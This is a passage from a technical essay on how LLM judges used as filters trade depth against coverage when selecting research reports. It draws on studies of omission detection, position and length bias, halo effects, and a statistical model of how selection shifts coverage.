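The reports in the three-report example all have the same length, so the length term is zero in every comparison and the correction changes no verdict. A judge that compares only depth still ranks B first, even though B is missing three facets.

Equal length removes the reward for adding padding. A fourth report could reach 2,800 words by treating five facets in 350 words each and repeating itself for 1,050. It would have the same coverage as B but less analysis, and no length advantage to offset that. But if the 1,050 words were polished, empty elaboration, a judge like GPT-4o-mini might still reward them as depth.

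Penalising length is riskier when one report covers more than the other. Suppose a report treats all eight facets at B's 560 words each, for a total of 4,480 words. A judge scores it 9 out of 10 and B 8, and the operator deducts one point per 1,000 words. The longer report drops to 4.52 and B to 5.20. B wins because the longer report's 1,680 extra words, all on the three facets that B omits, added one point to its score but 1.68 points to its penalty.

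Rewriting reports to the same length can create a similar problem before the judge sees them. Cutting the 4,480-word report to 2,800 words could mean shortening every facet, which produces A, or dropping three facets, which produces B. Zeng and colleagues instead regenerate the shorter answer with a longer target length. If the lengths still differ by more than 10 words after several attempts, they ask a model to pad the answer without changing its meaning. Applied to research reports, this method could turn the original 1,750-word report into A, B or a padded version of itself, depending on how the model interprets the new target.

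An operator can test whether a judge favors breadth or depth by giving it broad and deep versions of the same answer at equal length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes rewriting instructions for such a pair. One version touches briefly on many aspects to sound comprehensive, and the other develops the most relevant aspect at roughly the same length. The broad version is deliberately vague, so this test puts coverage at a greater disadvantage than a comparison between A and B would. A fairer test would require the broad answer to satisfy every item on the checklist.

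## Whether judges notice what a report leaves out

A judge can protect coverage only if it notices what a report leaves out, which is harder than noticing a mistake. If a report on electric buses gives the wrong figure for winter range, the judge can flag the figure and quote it in its reasons. If the report never mentions winter range, the judge has to infer that a town with cold winters needs this information, then confirm that it appears nowhere in 10,000 tokens of other material.

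### Missing lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a much easier version of this task in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave 14 models both the original and the shortened text, and asked them to list the missing lines. A patient person could do this by comparing the two texts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. F1 penalises both missed lines and lines wrongly listed as missing. On the code changes, no model scored above 40%.

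The same models were good at finding additions. When the researchers inserted lines about Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. Their scores on omissions were about 57 points lower on average. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a judge may not notice when a report leaves out a single facet.

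Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the attention mechanism, which a language model uses to link each piece of text to other relevant pieces, because a gap contains nothing to link to. In support of this, they found that performance rose by 35.7% on average when they put a visible marker wherever a line was missing. A judge of research reports can't use this remedy, because whoever inserts the markers must already know what is missing. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do considerably better.

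### Clinical notes with one fact removed

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges of clinical notes for the same weakness. Some clinics use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, and a judge can then check each note against the transcript. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a complete note and a copy with one planted error. The error was a missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

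Removing a fact completely from a note was surprisingly difficult. About a third of the facts in the complete notes appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the removal attempts failed a later check, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

The eight judge designs all used the same GPT model and saw one note at a time, but they differed in three ways. The judge checked either accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and ran either once or eight times. The main measure is the share of pairs in which the flawed note received the worse result, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

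The table shows three of the eight designs: an existing method called G-Eval, which scores several criteria separately, and two methods that worked better. The last two columns show how often each design flagged a single note that had an omission and how often it wrongly flagged a complete note.

| Method | Pairs with an omission | Pairs with an added or altered fact | Omissions flagged | False alarms |
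|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes or no, one run | 0.500 | 0.875 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, eight runs | 0.591 | 0.869 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight runs | 0.634 | 0.939 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| G-Eval | 0.568 | 0.890 | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 0.795 | 0.661 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt that lists and checks facts | 0.670 | 0.978 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

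Ties explain many of the failures. The design that scored accuracy and completeness in a single run gave both notes the same score in 63% of the omission pairs and ranked 27% correctly, which leaves about 10% ranked the wrong way round. Using eight runs cut the ties to 41% and raised the correct share to 43%. But the judge was right in about 73% of the pairs it did not tie in both cases, so the extra runs broke ties without making it better at recognising the incomplete note.

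The gap doesn't seem to be specific to one model. A Gemini model running two of the designs scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. But the gap may not occur in all kinds of reviewing. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The physicians had a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

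### Remedies that did little

Telling the judge to check for completeness raised its discrimination on omissions by about 0.05 on average, but also made it more likely to flag any note, complete or not. The yes-or-no designs that checked completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the complete ones.

The researchers then tested three versions of the prompt for a judge already in commercial use. The original prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors", and deleting it did not help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the share of omissions flagged from 13.1% to 25.6% without more false alarms, but the judge still wrongly flagged 12.1% of complete notes. Its discrimination between paired notes was only 0.556.

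Automatic prompt optimisation did no better. The researchers used GEPA, a program that rewrites a judge's prompt based on its mistakes, and tested the new prompts on consultations not used in the optimisation. The best rewrite of the strongest ordinary judge's prompt improved discrimination by 0.004, far less than the normal variation between runs.

All these judges answered without extended reasoning, in at most 1,024 tokens. Many current judges do reason before they answer, and a larger reasoning budget raised the plain completeness judge's score from 0.570 to 0.670 on a smaller set of 131 omissions. But reasoning also improved performance on added and altered facts, and it widened the gap between those errors and omissions.

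### Listing the facts first

The more successful methods replace the question "is anything missing?" with questions about particular facts. In one such pipeline, which checks notes against transcripts, a model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts, leaving about 38 per note, and grades the importance of those that remain. The judge then marks each fact present or absent, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

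The other method puts the same procedure into one prompt. GEPA had produced this prompt in an early search, but it was of little use until the researchers gave the judge enough reasoning budget to follow it. They ran the prompt three times on each note and took the majority result.

Suppose a clinic checks 100 notes, half of which lack a fact. At the rates in the table, the pipeline would flag about 12 of the 50 incomplete notes and one of the complete ones. The single prompt would flag about 18 incomplete notes and three complete ones. These warnings are useful, but both methods would miss most of the incomplete notes. The pipeline costs $0.45 per note, about ten times as much as the single prompt, but it identifies the missing fact, while the single prompt gives only a score.

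In a further test, the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score. Discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634, compared with 0.786 for a pipeline that gave a verdict on each fact. So a judge with a complete list of requirements in its prompt can still overlook an omission if it only has to give an overall score.

Averaging the verdicts also makes omissions harder to detect. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The gap is small because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on this average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. Averaging is less of a problem on a short checklist, where missing one of eight facets lowers the score by 12.5 points.

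Both methods almost always failed when the main statement of a fact was missing but a restatement remained elsewhere, usually under a different heading. The pipeline caught none of these 57 cases, and the single prompt caught four. Similarly, a research report might mention regulation in its summary but lack the section on it. Under a lenient checklist, regulation would count as covered, though the reader would learn almost nothing about it.

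The pipeline was also worse than the ordinary judges at detecting added or altered facts. A false statement doesn't reduce the share of required facts present, so a check for omissions can't replace a check for accuracy.

### How far the clinical results apply

A judge of clinical notes has a transcript that contains everything the note should record. A judge of research reports usually has only the question and has to infer what a complete answer requires, so omissions should be harder to notice. But a facet can take up several hundred words, so a missing one may be more obvious than a single allergy left out of a clinical note. We therefore can't use the rates from clinical notes to predict how many missing facets a report judge would catch.

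The test may also be circular, because the pipeline lists facts from a transcript in much the same way that the researchers built the test. To address this, they tried a simpler fact-checking method that shared none of the pipeline's prompts. It scored 0.801 on the same omission pairs, compared with the pipeline's 0.786. A physician also sided with the pipeline in ten out of ten disagreements with the best ordinary judge, but that physician was one of the researchers, and they build evaluation tools commercially. They have released the benchmark, the prompts and most of the judgements, so others can check the results.

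The methods were much less precise on 261 notes from commercial products. The false-alarm rate rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single prompt, partly because real notes leave out many things that a careful list includes. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. Anyone using such a method on research reports would need to set the threshold using their own reports.

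### What a second report reveals

Unlike Fox and colleagues' judges, a pairwise judge has a second text on the same subject, which it can use as a rough, unplanned checklist. If report A has a section on regulation, for example, the judge can check whether report B covers regulation too.

How much one report reveals about the other's omissions depends on whether both omit the same things. Suppose a question has eight facets and reports A and B each omit two. If the omissions are unrelated, each facet missing from A has a one in four chance of also being missing from B, so B would cover an average of 1.5 of the two facets A omits. If both reports relied on the same search results and omit the same two facets, B would cover neither. Two runs of one system probably fall somewhere in between.

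A facet missing from both reports doesn't affect which one is more complete, so the judge can still choose correctly between them. But the comparison doesn't show the operator that the winner is incomplete, so the operator still needs a list of what the question requires.

The judge may miss an omission even when the other report contains the missing facet. The models in *AbsenceBench* had both texts and still overlooked missing lines. Two research reports are harder to align because they use different words and a different order. Hundreds of details also appear in only one of the reports, and most are not required. The judge has to distinguish omissions that matter, such as regulation, from those that don't, such as an anecdote.

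No published study appears to have measured this advantage on research reports. Soumik's test with truncated answers comes closest, but those answers were short and had lost more than half their text. Liu and colleagues compared the two judging formats but did not isolate omissions. A direct test would be to remove one facet from a finished report, repair the transitions, and have the same judge score the two versions separately and then compare them side by side.

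### When judges chose the less complete report

One case from Liu and colleagues' benchmark shows that material missing from one report can appear in the other without changing the verdict. The question concerned two ways to improve small language models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, while distillation trains it on a larger model's output. The checklist's nine items, grouped here by subject, had a total weight of 18.

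| What the checklist required | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why distillation works better for small models (three items) | 6 | Covered | Missing |
| Evidence that reinforcement learning can help them (one item) | 2 | Missing | Covered |
| How a model's size and capacity affect the choice (two items) | 4 | Covered | Covered |
| Multi-stage training, self-improvement and industry examples (three items) | 6 | Missing | Missing |
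| Weighted coverage | 18 | 10/18 = 0.556 | 6/18 = 0.333 |

Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all chose report B. They praised its recent sources and its concrete results, such as a rise from 63% to 80% on a mathematics test. Report A had 21 references, but it repeatedly cited one older model and a blog post.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the judges applied criteria that were not in the checklist, rather than missing content. The judges' explanations support the claim about criteria, but they don't rule out an overlooked omission. A judge could write about fresh sources whether it never noticed the missing argument or noticed it and considered it unimportant. Asking each judge which report better explained the advantages of distillation would help distinguish the two possibilities.

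Choosing report B was also more reasonable than it looks from the coverage scores. Report B compared the two methods, but o3-mini, which marked the checklist, found no explicit explanation of why distillation was superior. Report A explained this but offered no experimental evidence that reinforcement learning helps small models. B was still the wrong choice for a filter that has to preserve the points on the checklist.

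The case also shows that pairwise comparison can miss omissions that both reports share. Both reports missed three items that made up a third of the total weight. Choosing A would have given better coverage, but A still included little more than half of what the checklist required.

### Asking which report is more comprehensive

If a general question leads judges to reward something else, the operator could ask them directly which report is more comprehensive. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) did this in *From Local to Global* to test GraphRAG, which answers questions about large document collections. GraphRAG builds a network of the people, places and ideas in a collection, summarises groups of related items, and combines the summaries into an answer. Ordinary retrieval instead finds the passages most similar to the question and answers from those.

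The judge compared two answers on one criterion at a time:

- Comprehensiveness is how much detail the answer gives "to cover all aspects and details of the question".
- Diversity is how varied the answer's perspectives and insights are.
- Empowerment is how well it helps the reader understand the topic and make informed judgements.
- Directness is how specifically and clearly it addresses the question.

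Directness served as a control because a broad, detailed answer should usually be less direct. If one system won on all four criteria, there would be reason to doubt the judge.

The test used 125 questions on each of two collections, one of podcast transcripts and one of news articles, with GPT-4 as the language model. Methods that drew on the whole collection beat ordinary retrieval on comprehensiveness in 72% to 83% of comparisons and on diversity in 62% to 82%. Ordinary retrieval always won on directness, as expected.

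The researchers also checked the verdicts by counting the factual claims in each answer. When the judge picked a clear winner on comprehensiveness, that answer had more claims 78% of the time. For diversity, they grouped similar claims and counted the groups, and the judge's pick had more groups 69% to 70% of the time. These figures exclude ties, which made up more than 60% of comparisons.

A claim count is a weak check on coverage. Thirty claims about the cost of electric buses would score higher than 20 claims spread over cost, range, charging and air quality. Longer answers also tend to contain more claims, so a preference for length could produce some of the agreement between claim counts and verdicts. The number of groups of claims is a better measure of how many facets an answer covers, but Edge and colleagues compared it with the diversity verdicts, not the comprehensiveness ones.

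The criterion's wording has the same problem, since it combines detail and aspects. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can matter by comparing ordinary retrieval with GraphRAG's whole-collection search on summaries of meetings and stories. The table gives GraphRAG's share of wins, averaged over both orders.

| Judge and material | Comprehensiveness | Diversity |
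|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, meetings | 29% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4, meetings | 3% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, stories | 16% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4, stories | 8% | 54% |

Ordinary retrieval won on comprehensiveness, whereas Edge and colleagues found the opposite. GraphRAG won on diversity, though only narrowly with the newer judge. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the reversal. Edge and colleagues asked about a whole collection, while most questions here were about a particular person or event, so a complete answer needed specific details that GraphRAG's summaries had lost.

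A separate comparison with human-written summaries for the same questions suggests that the comprehensiveness verdicts followed a real difference between the systems. The summaries from ordinary retrieval reproduced about twice as many of the human summaries' two-word sequences as the other system's did. On stories, the figures were 8.4% and 4.5%.

Han and colleagues defined comprehensiveness as coverage of the details that the query requires, and diversity as a broad, inclusive view. For a narrow question, a coverage checklist would list those same details. For a broad one, a judge that takes "comprehensive" to mean detailed could choose a report that treats five facets at length over one that treats all eight. Asking about diversity would not necessarily fix this, because a report can offer many viewpoints on one facet. The judge's instructions need to define coverage as the number of required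 facets treated, and preferably name those facets.

Giving the judge a specific criterion doesn't remove position bias either. When Han and colleagues compared ordinary retrieval with a different GraphRAG search on meeting data, GPT-4o gave GraphRAG 97% of the comprehensiveness wins with the answers in one order and 12% with the order reversed.

### The halo effect

Separate criteria are useful only if the judge evaluates them separately. In a halo effect, an overall impression influences the score on every criterion. A judge that scores a report's analysis highly may also score its coverage and readability highly, even if the report omits three facets. The scores then appear to confirm each other, although they all reflect the same overall impression.

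Results where one system wins on every criterion are consistent with a halo effect but don't prove it. In *FG-RAG* (2025), a paper on another retrieval system, the new system beat two rivals on comprehensiveness, diversity, empowerment and overall quality in all 40 published comparisons. Its overall win rate always stayed within 4.4 points of its win rate on comprehensiveness. The judge may have based both verdicts on a single impression, or comprehensiveness may have been the main reason the answers were better.

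A control such as directness would help distinguish these explanations, but later studies have not always kept it. *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (Zhou, Su et al., 2025) used GPT-4o as the judge and the same four criteria as *FG-RAG*. Those criteria do not include directness, so there is none on which we would expect a broad and detailed answer to lose.

In the studies by Edge and colleagues and Han and colleagues, judges chose different winners on different criteria, so the halo effect isn't total. But the systems they compared wrote noticeably different kinds of answers. Two runs of the same system differ less, so a judge's overall impression could have more influence on each criterion.

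RACE's scores for comprehensiveness and depth rise and fall together across systems, which raises the same suspicion. These scores are averages, so they don't show how closely the two agree on reports that answer the same question. Liu and colleagues give RACE scores for two reports on how wealthy governments invest. The winning report leads by 8.3 points on comprehensiveness, 7.1 on insight, 5.9 on instruction-following and 5.4 on readability. Liu and colleagues describe its advantage as most pronounced in insight, but its lead in comprehensiveness is larger.

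One pair can't establish a correlation. The rest of the benchmark would give a biased estimate, because the rule that scores had to be consistent removed many of the cases in which one report is deeper and another is more complete.

An experiment could test for a halo effect by changing one quality at a time. Researchers would improve a report's prose without changing its content, then ask the judge which version covers more of the question. They would also remove a facet from the original without changing its style, then ask which version reads better. An unbiased judge would rate both pairs as ties. If the judge consistently preferred the polished version for coverage or the complete version for style, its scores on those criteria would not be independent.

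## What selection does to coverage

Choosing the deeper report can raise coverage, lower it or leave it unchanged. This depends on whether deeper candidates also tend to be more complete, and on how much weight the judge gives to coverage. A simple model of these two factors shows where coverage starts to fall.

### A simple model of the filter

Consider several candidate reports on one question. D is a report's depth and C its coverage, each measured in standard deviations from the average candidate, so a report with D = 1 is one standard deviation deeper than average. Both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the correlation between them is r. The judge's score for a report is

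score = aD + bC + noise,

where a is the weight on depth, b is the weight on coverage, and the noise stands for everything else that affects the verdict. The weight a is positive, and the filter keeps the report with the highest score. These are simplifying assumptions, not measurements of any real judge.

The covariance between coverage and the score is ar + b. The first part is the coverage that comes along with depth, and the second is the judge's direct reward for coverage. Dividing by the standard deviation of the score turns this covariance into a correlation. The winner's score is on average m(N) standard deviations above the mean, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables, about 1.03 for four candidates. Multiplying the two gives

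expected change in coverage = m(N) × (ar + b) / sd(score).

In the formula for the expected change in depth, a + br replaces ar + b. Since m(N) and the standard deviation are always positive, coverage falls exactly when b is less than −ar. If deeper reports tend to be more complete, r is positive, and selection raises coverage even when the judge ignores it. If r is −0.6 and a is 1, coverage falls if b is below 0.6.

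With four candidates, no noise, a = 1, r = −0.6 and b = 0.5, the variance of the score is 1 + 0.25 − 0.6 = 0.65, so its standard deviation is about 0.81. Depth rises by 1.03 × 0.7/0.81, or 0.89 standard deviations, and coverage falls by 1.03 × 0.1/0.81, or 0.13. If b is 1 instead, the standard deviation of the score is 0.89, and depth and coverage both rise by 1.03 × 0.4/0.89, or 0.46.

The first judge gives coverage half as much weight as depth, but coverage still falls slightly. If the candidates' coverage has a standard deviation of one facet, the filter loses about one facet for every eight reports it keeps.

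Noise shrinks both effects without changing their signs. In the first case, noise with a standard deviation of 1 cuts the gain in depth to 0.56 and the loss of coverage to 0.08. The filter still loses one unit of coverage for every seven units of depth it gains. A less accurate judge therefore harms coverage less, but only because it is worse at selecting for anything.

### Larger pools

Adding candidates increases m(N) and so strengthens whatever effect the judge already has. The table continues the two cases, still without noise.

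| Candidates | m(N) | Depth, b = 0.5 | Coverage, b = 0.5 | Depth and coverage, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | +0.49 | −0.07 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 1.03 | +0.89 | −0.13 | +0.46 |
| 8 | 1.42 | +1.24 | −0.18 | +0.64 |
| 20 | 1.87 | +1.62 | −0.23 | +0.84 |
| 40 | 2.16 | +1.88 | −0.27 | +0.97 |

Increasing the number of candidate reports from 4 to 40 roughly doubles each effect, so generating more reports can't make up for a judge that strikes the wrong balance between depth and coverage.

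Overall quality seems to grow at about this rate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct chose the best of several answers, and a larger model graded the choice. The average gain over a single answer was 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 with 40. The second gain is 2.2 times the first, close to the 2.1 times that the simple model predicts.

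The model also implies that recovery, the share of the possible improvement that a judge captures, equals the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. Landesberg's results for five judges roughly match this, with within-prompt correlations from 0.23 to 0.70 and recoveries from 18.6% to 69.4%. The arithmetic therefore looks sound for a single quality, but neither study measured coverage.

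### Length, missed omissions and failed reports

The model leaves out length, which can matter a lot. If the judge also rewards length with weight k, the numerator becomes ar + b + k × (the correlation between coverage and length). Some evidence on that correlation comes from TREC, a series of evaluations in which the US standards agency NIST scores systems from many teams. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) report in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* that longer answers to the same topic tended to cover more, with average rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.72 depending on the checklist.

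With a correlation of 0.42 and k = 0.5, length adds 0.21 to the numerator. In the first worked case, that would turn −0.10 into +0.11, so coverage would rise. Verbosity bias can therefore prevent a loss of coverage by accident, and matching the reports' lengths would bring the loss back.

The model also assumes that the judge sees each report's true coverage, but judges miss many omissions. Suppose the judge's impression of coverage has a correlation of only 0.5 with true coverage and is otherwise random. An operator who sets b to 1 then gets an effective b of 0.5, and coverage falls by 0.09 instead of rising by 0.46. A halo effect would make this worse, because the judge would credit deep reports with coverage they don't have.

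Failed reports violate the assumption of normal distributions. In one of Zendel and colleagues' runs, an agent wrote a 922-word report on compliance rules for hiring software. A reviewing step prompted the agent to add a citation to the first sentence. The agent returned only that sentence, 21 words long, and the system accepted it as the whole report. It covered nothing on the checklist and lost all eight of its comparisons.

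A failure like this can reverse the sign of r. Among reports A, B and C from the earlier example, which each divide 2,800 words among eight, five and seven facets respectively, the correlation between coverage and words per facet is −0.99. Adding a fourth report with no coverage and no depth raises it to +0.73. With r positive, the formula predicts that choosing the deepest report will increase coverage, but the deepest report is still B, whose coverage of 0.625 is the average of the four. An operator should therefore remove obvious failures before estimating r.

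Many filters keep every report above a set score instead of only the best one, and the same sign condition applies to them. In a large pool, keeping the top quarter by score changes the multiplier from 1.03 to 1.27. But a threshold also changes how many reports remain for each question, and some questions will have none.

### Whether deeper reports cover more

No published study appears to report r for several runs of one system on the same question. Most available correlations are calculated from the averages of different systems, and those are strongly positive. In Huang and colleagues' results, the correlation between breadth and depth is 0.82 overall and 0.98 among the seven models that used the same search tools and budget.

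One comparison in the same results is closer to what a filter does, because the model stays the same. When Qwen3.8 Max switched from its own web search to the researchers' search tools, its breadth rose from 31.1 to 46.6 and its depth from 44.1 to 50.4. Better search seems to have improved both, breadth more than depth. If a filter's candidates differ mainly in what the search returned, r is probably positive. However, both scores are calculated from the same marks on the same tree of relations, which makes them more likely to rise and fall together.

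Overlapping definitions have a similar effect. Du and colleagues' prompt for writing criteria defines comprehensiveness as the "breadth, depth, and relevance of information coverage". A judge following this definition would give a deep report extra credit for comprehensiveness, so the correlation of 0.99 between the two scores partly reflects the instructions.

Using one judge for both scores can also raise the correlation. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, found that raw scores for different traits correlated at 0.48 to 0.79. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so this doesn't prove a halo effect. Trained human raters' scores also correlated at 0.54 to 0.74 on a sample of essays. After adjusting for each essay's overall quality, the audit found that the judges' scores still correlated at 0.26 on average, with no credible evidence that this was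 higher than in trained humans.

If a judge's general impression of a report affects both its depth and coverage scores, even moderately, it could hide a real conflict between the two. For example, if the true correlation is −0.3 and the judge adds the same random impression, with a variance of 0.5, to both scores, the measured correlation is (−0.3 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or +0.13. Scoring coverage with a checklist and depth with a separate judge, using several reports on each question, would give a safer estimate.

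Length affects r as well as the judge's score. Suppose depth and coverage each have a correlation of 0.6 with length, but a correlation of −0.6 with each other among reports of equal length. Across the whole pool, r is then 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.64, or about −0.02, so the conflict appears only when the operator matches the reports' lengths. A value of r measured on reports of varying length therefore can't justify a depth filter for reports of equal length.

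### How much weight judges give coverage

An operator doesn't need separate values for a, b and r. It is enough to know how often the more complete of two reports on the same question wins. If c is the correlation between coverage and the judge's score, the model gives

P(more complete report wins) = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π.

The more complete report wins 46% of pairs in the first worked case and 65% in the second. The first figure is so close to 50% that an operator would need about 600 independent pairs to distinguish it from chance. A larger effect would take far fewer pairs to detect.

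*JudgeProfile* (2026) lists how well various attributes of a text predict judges' preferences. Depth and breadth each predicted them with 64.7% accuracy, and verbosity with 58.7%. In the simple model, this means that a and b are equal, so coverage can't fall whatever the value of r. This is encouraging, but breadth in this list is not the same as coverage of a checklist. Elaboration also scored 64.7%, so the attributes may largely describe the same texts.

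People's votes give a similar figure. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to list the facts, or nuggets, that a good answer should contain, about 12.5 per question. It then compared each answer's share of these facts with people's votes on 5,103 pairs of answers from search systems. Among the 3,475 pairs where people chose a winner, the preferred answer clearly had more of the facts in 1,862 and clearly fewer in 817. Counting each near-tie as half a win, the more complete answer won 65% of the time.

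This test may favour completeness because GPT-4.1 wrote the list partly from the two answers. A fact that appeared only in the longer answer could therefore become a requirement. The same researchers also used GPT-4.1 as a pairwise judge, but they compared its verdicts with people's votes, not with the fact counts, so the study doesn't show how much coverage affected those verdicts.

Zendel and colleagues provide both kinds of data for research reports. Before submitting their systems to TREC, they had GPT-5.6-Luna compare reports from six of them with a baseline's on 119 topics, showing each pair in both orders. NIST later published coverage scores for the same systems on 17 of those topics, for which GPT-6.1 Sol marked the reports against checklists written by people. Vital points are those that a good answer must contain. The system names are the team's own.

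| System | Wins against the baseline | Average words | Coverage of vital points | Coverage of all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sol-research-first | 91.2% | 937 | 0.892 | 0.887 |
| sol-default | 90.3% | 883 | 0.790 | 0.861 |
| brief-hybrid | 84.9% | 834 | 0.892 | 0.909 |
| brief-base | 83.6% | 830 | 0.824 | 0.862 |
| facets | 11.3% | 613 | 0.831 | 0.841 |
| facetrag | 0.0% | 389 | 0.600 | 0.622 |

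The judge's ranking of the systems matches their order by length exactly, but not their order by coverage. The facets system covered more of the vital points than sol-default, yet it won only 11.3% of its comparisons, while sol-default won 90.3%. A filter using this judge would have rejected nearly all of the facets system's reports, although they contained most of what the checklists required.

These differences in coverage are uncertain. The four systems at the top of the table did not differ significantly on any coverage measure. On another 25 topics with machine-written checklists, facets covered 0.390 of the vital points and sol-default covered 0.630, so the judge's preferences may reflect a difference that the first checklists missed. Results also varied with the judge. On the same 20 topics, the win rate of the team's system against the baseline was 17.5% with GPT-5.6-Sol as the judge,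 25.0% with GPT-5.6-Terra and 45.0% with GPT-5.6-Luna. A value of b measured for one judge therefore may not hold for another, even in the same family.

The judge's instructions can also raise b. *CogGen* combines completeness and depth into one score called "Content Depth and Insight", so a judge that followed its prompt would reward coverage even though the operator had asked for depth. Two filters described as selecting for depth could therefore have opposite effects on coverage.

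### Coverage before and after selection

Researchers could test the effect of selection on coverage directly by generating several reports on each question, marking them all against a checklist, running the pairwise filter, and comparing the winners' coverage with the average for all the candidates. No published study appears to have done this with research reports.

The nearest evidence comes from people's side-by-side comparisons of reports. TREC's assessors compared reports from across the whole track, including those from two of Zendel and colleagues' systems, sol-research-first and owa-glm5, which runs on the open model GLM-5. The resulting ratings don't show how often one of the two beat the other directly. On the first 17 topics, the assessors judged each report as a whole, and owa-glm5 had the better record on 13, although it covered less on average (0.821 of all points against 0.887).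 Choosing between them at random would give an average coverage of 0.854, so always keeping owa-glm5, which had the better overall record, would lower coverage by about 3 percentage points.

For example, on a question about school safety, the report from owa-glm5 covered a third of the checklist but won 13 of its 14 comparisons. The one from sol-research-first covered 83% but won six, lost six and tied two. Readability may have played a part, since owa-glm5's reports were easier to read on all 17 topics. But people did not prefer them most strongly on the topics where readability differed most, so the cause remains unclear.

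On another 25 topics, the assessors first listed important points from source documents and then compared the reports. This time sol-research-first, the more complete system, was rated higher, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Always keeping its reports would raise average coverage from 0.654 to 0.702. Writing a list first might make people value coverage more, but this can't be established by comparing the two rounds because their topics also differed.

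*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) measures coverage before and after selection, but the candidates are checklist items, not reports. A model generated a large pool of items for judging due-diligence work, and the pool contained 87.6% of the points in a reference list. When a selector without access to that list kept 30 items, they contained 20% to 29% of the reference points, depending on the task. A selector that could see the list kept 78% to 86% of the points with the same number of items, so most of the loss came from choosing the wrong items rather than from the limit of 30.

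The test covered only four tasks, and no real filter has access to the reference list. Still, the test shows that a selection from a pool with excellent coverage can have poor coverage, possibly because several highly ranked items make nearly the same point. The same could happen to a collection of reports if a filter judges each one without accounting for what the others already contain.

### Points found only in the losing reports

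A filter that raises average coverage can still discard useful material. Suppose one report covers facets 1 to 5 of eight and another covers facets 4 to 8. Together they cover all eight, but whichever wins covers only five. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues give a real example in which a user asked only "Potatoes". One answer discussed their history and nutritional value, while the other discussed cooking methods and varieties. The user preferred the second, so a filter that followed this preference would have discarded the material on history and nutrition.

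How much coverage is lost by selecting one report depends on how much the candidates' omissions overlap. If each of four reports has an independent 70% chance of covering each of eight facets, a report chosen at random covers 5.6 on average. The most complete of the four covers 6.9, and all four together cover 7.9. Even a perfect judge of coverage would miss about one facet that only merging the candidates could recover. If all the reports omit the same facets, merging them recovers none of those facets.

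A small bias can also make a facet rarer across a collection. Suppose 30% of candidate reports discuss regulation, and the filter keeps one of two reports on each question. When only one of them discusses regulation, the judge picks that one 40% of the time, perhaps because regulation takes space from the main analysis. The share of kept reports that discuss regulation is then 0.3² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 25.8%. If a model trained on those reports reproduces that share and the process repeats, the share falls to 13% after five rounds. The drop in each round looks small, so an operator should track how often each facet appears across all the kept reports.

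### Topics on which every candidate fails

A filter with a minimum standard can remove whole topics. Suppose a collection has 100 easy topics, where a report passes 80% of the time, and 100 hard ones, where it passes 10% of the time. If each topic has four independent candidate reports, almost all the easy topics keep at least one report, but only about 34 of the hard ones do. Hard topics fall from half of the topics covered to about a quarter, even though every remaining report meets the standard.

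*DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) repeatedly trained Mistral-7B on its own solutions to maths problems, pairing correct answers with incorrect ones. A problem contributed no training pairs if the pool held no correct answers to it, or no incorrect ones. Training could therefore leave out the problems that the model most needed to learn, along with the ones it had already mastered. This could exclude many hard problems, since 50 attempts produced no correct answer to about 40% of the test questions from MATH, a set of difficult problems.

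Research reports rarely have a single correct answer, so which topics disappear depends on the passing standard. An operator can at least list the topics with no surviving report. Without that list, high average coverage among the remaining reports could hide the loss of entire topics.

### Evidence from preference training and data selection

Three studies from 2025 examine how training a model on the results of selection affects the variety of its writing. They don't measure variety in a set of filtered reports, so they are only indirect evidence about filters.

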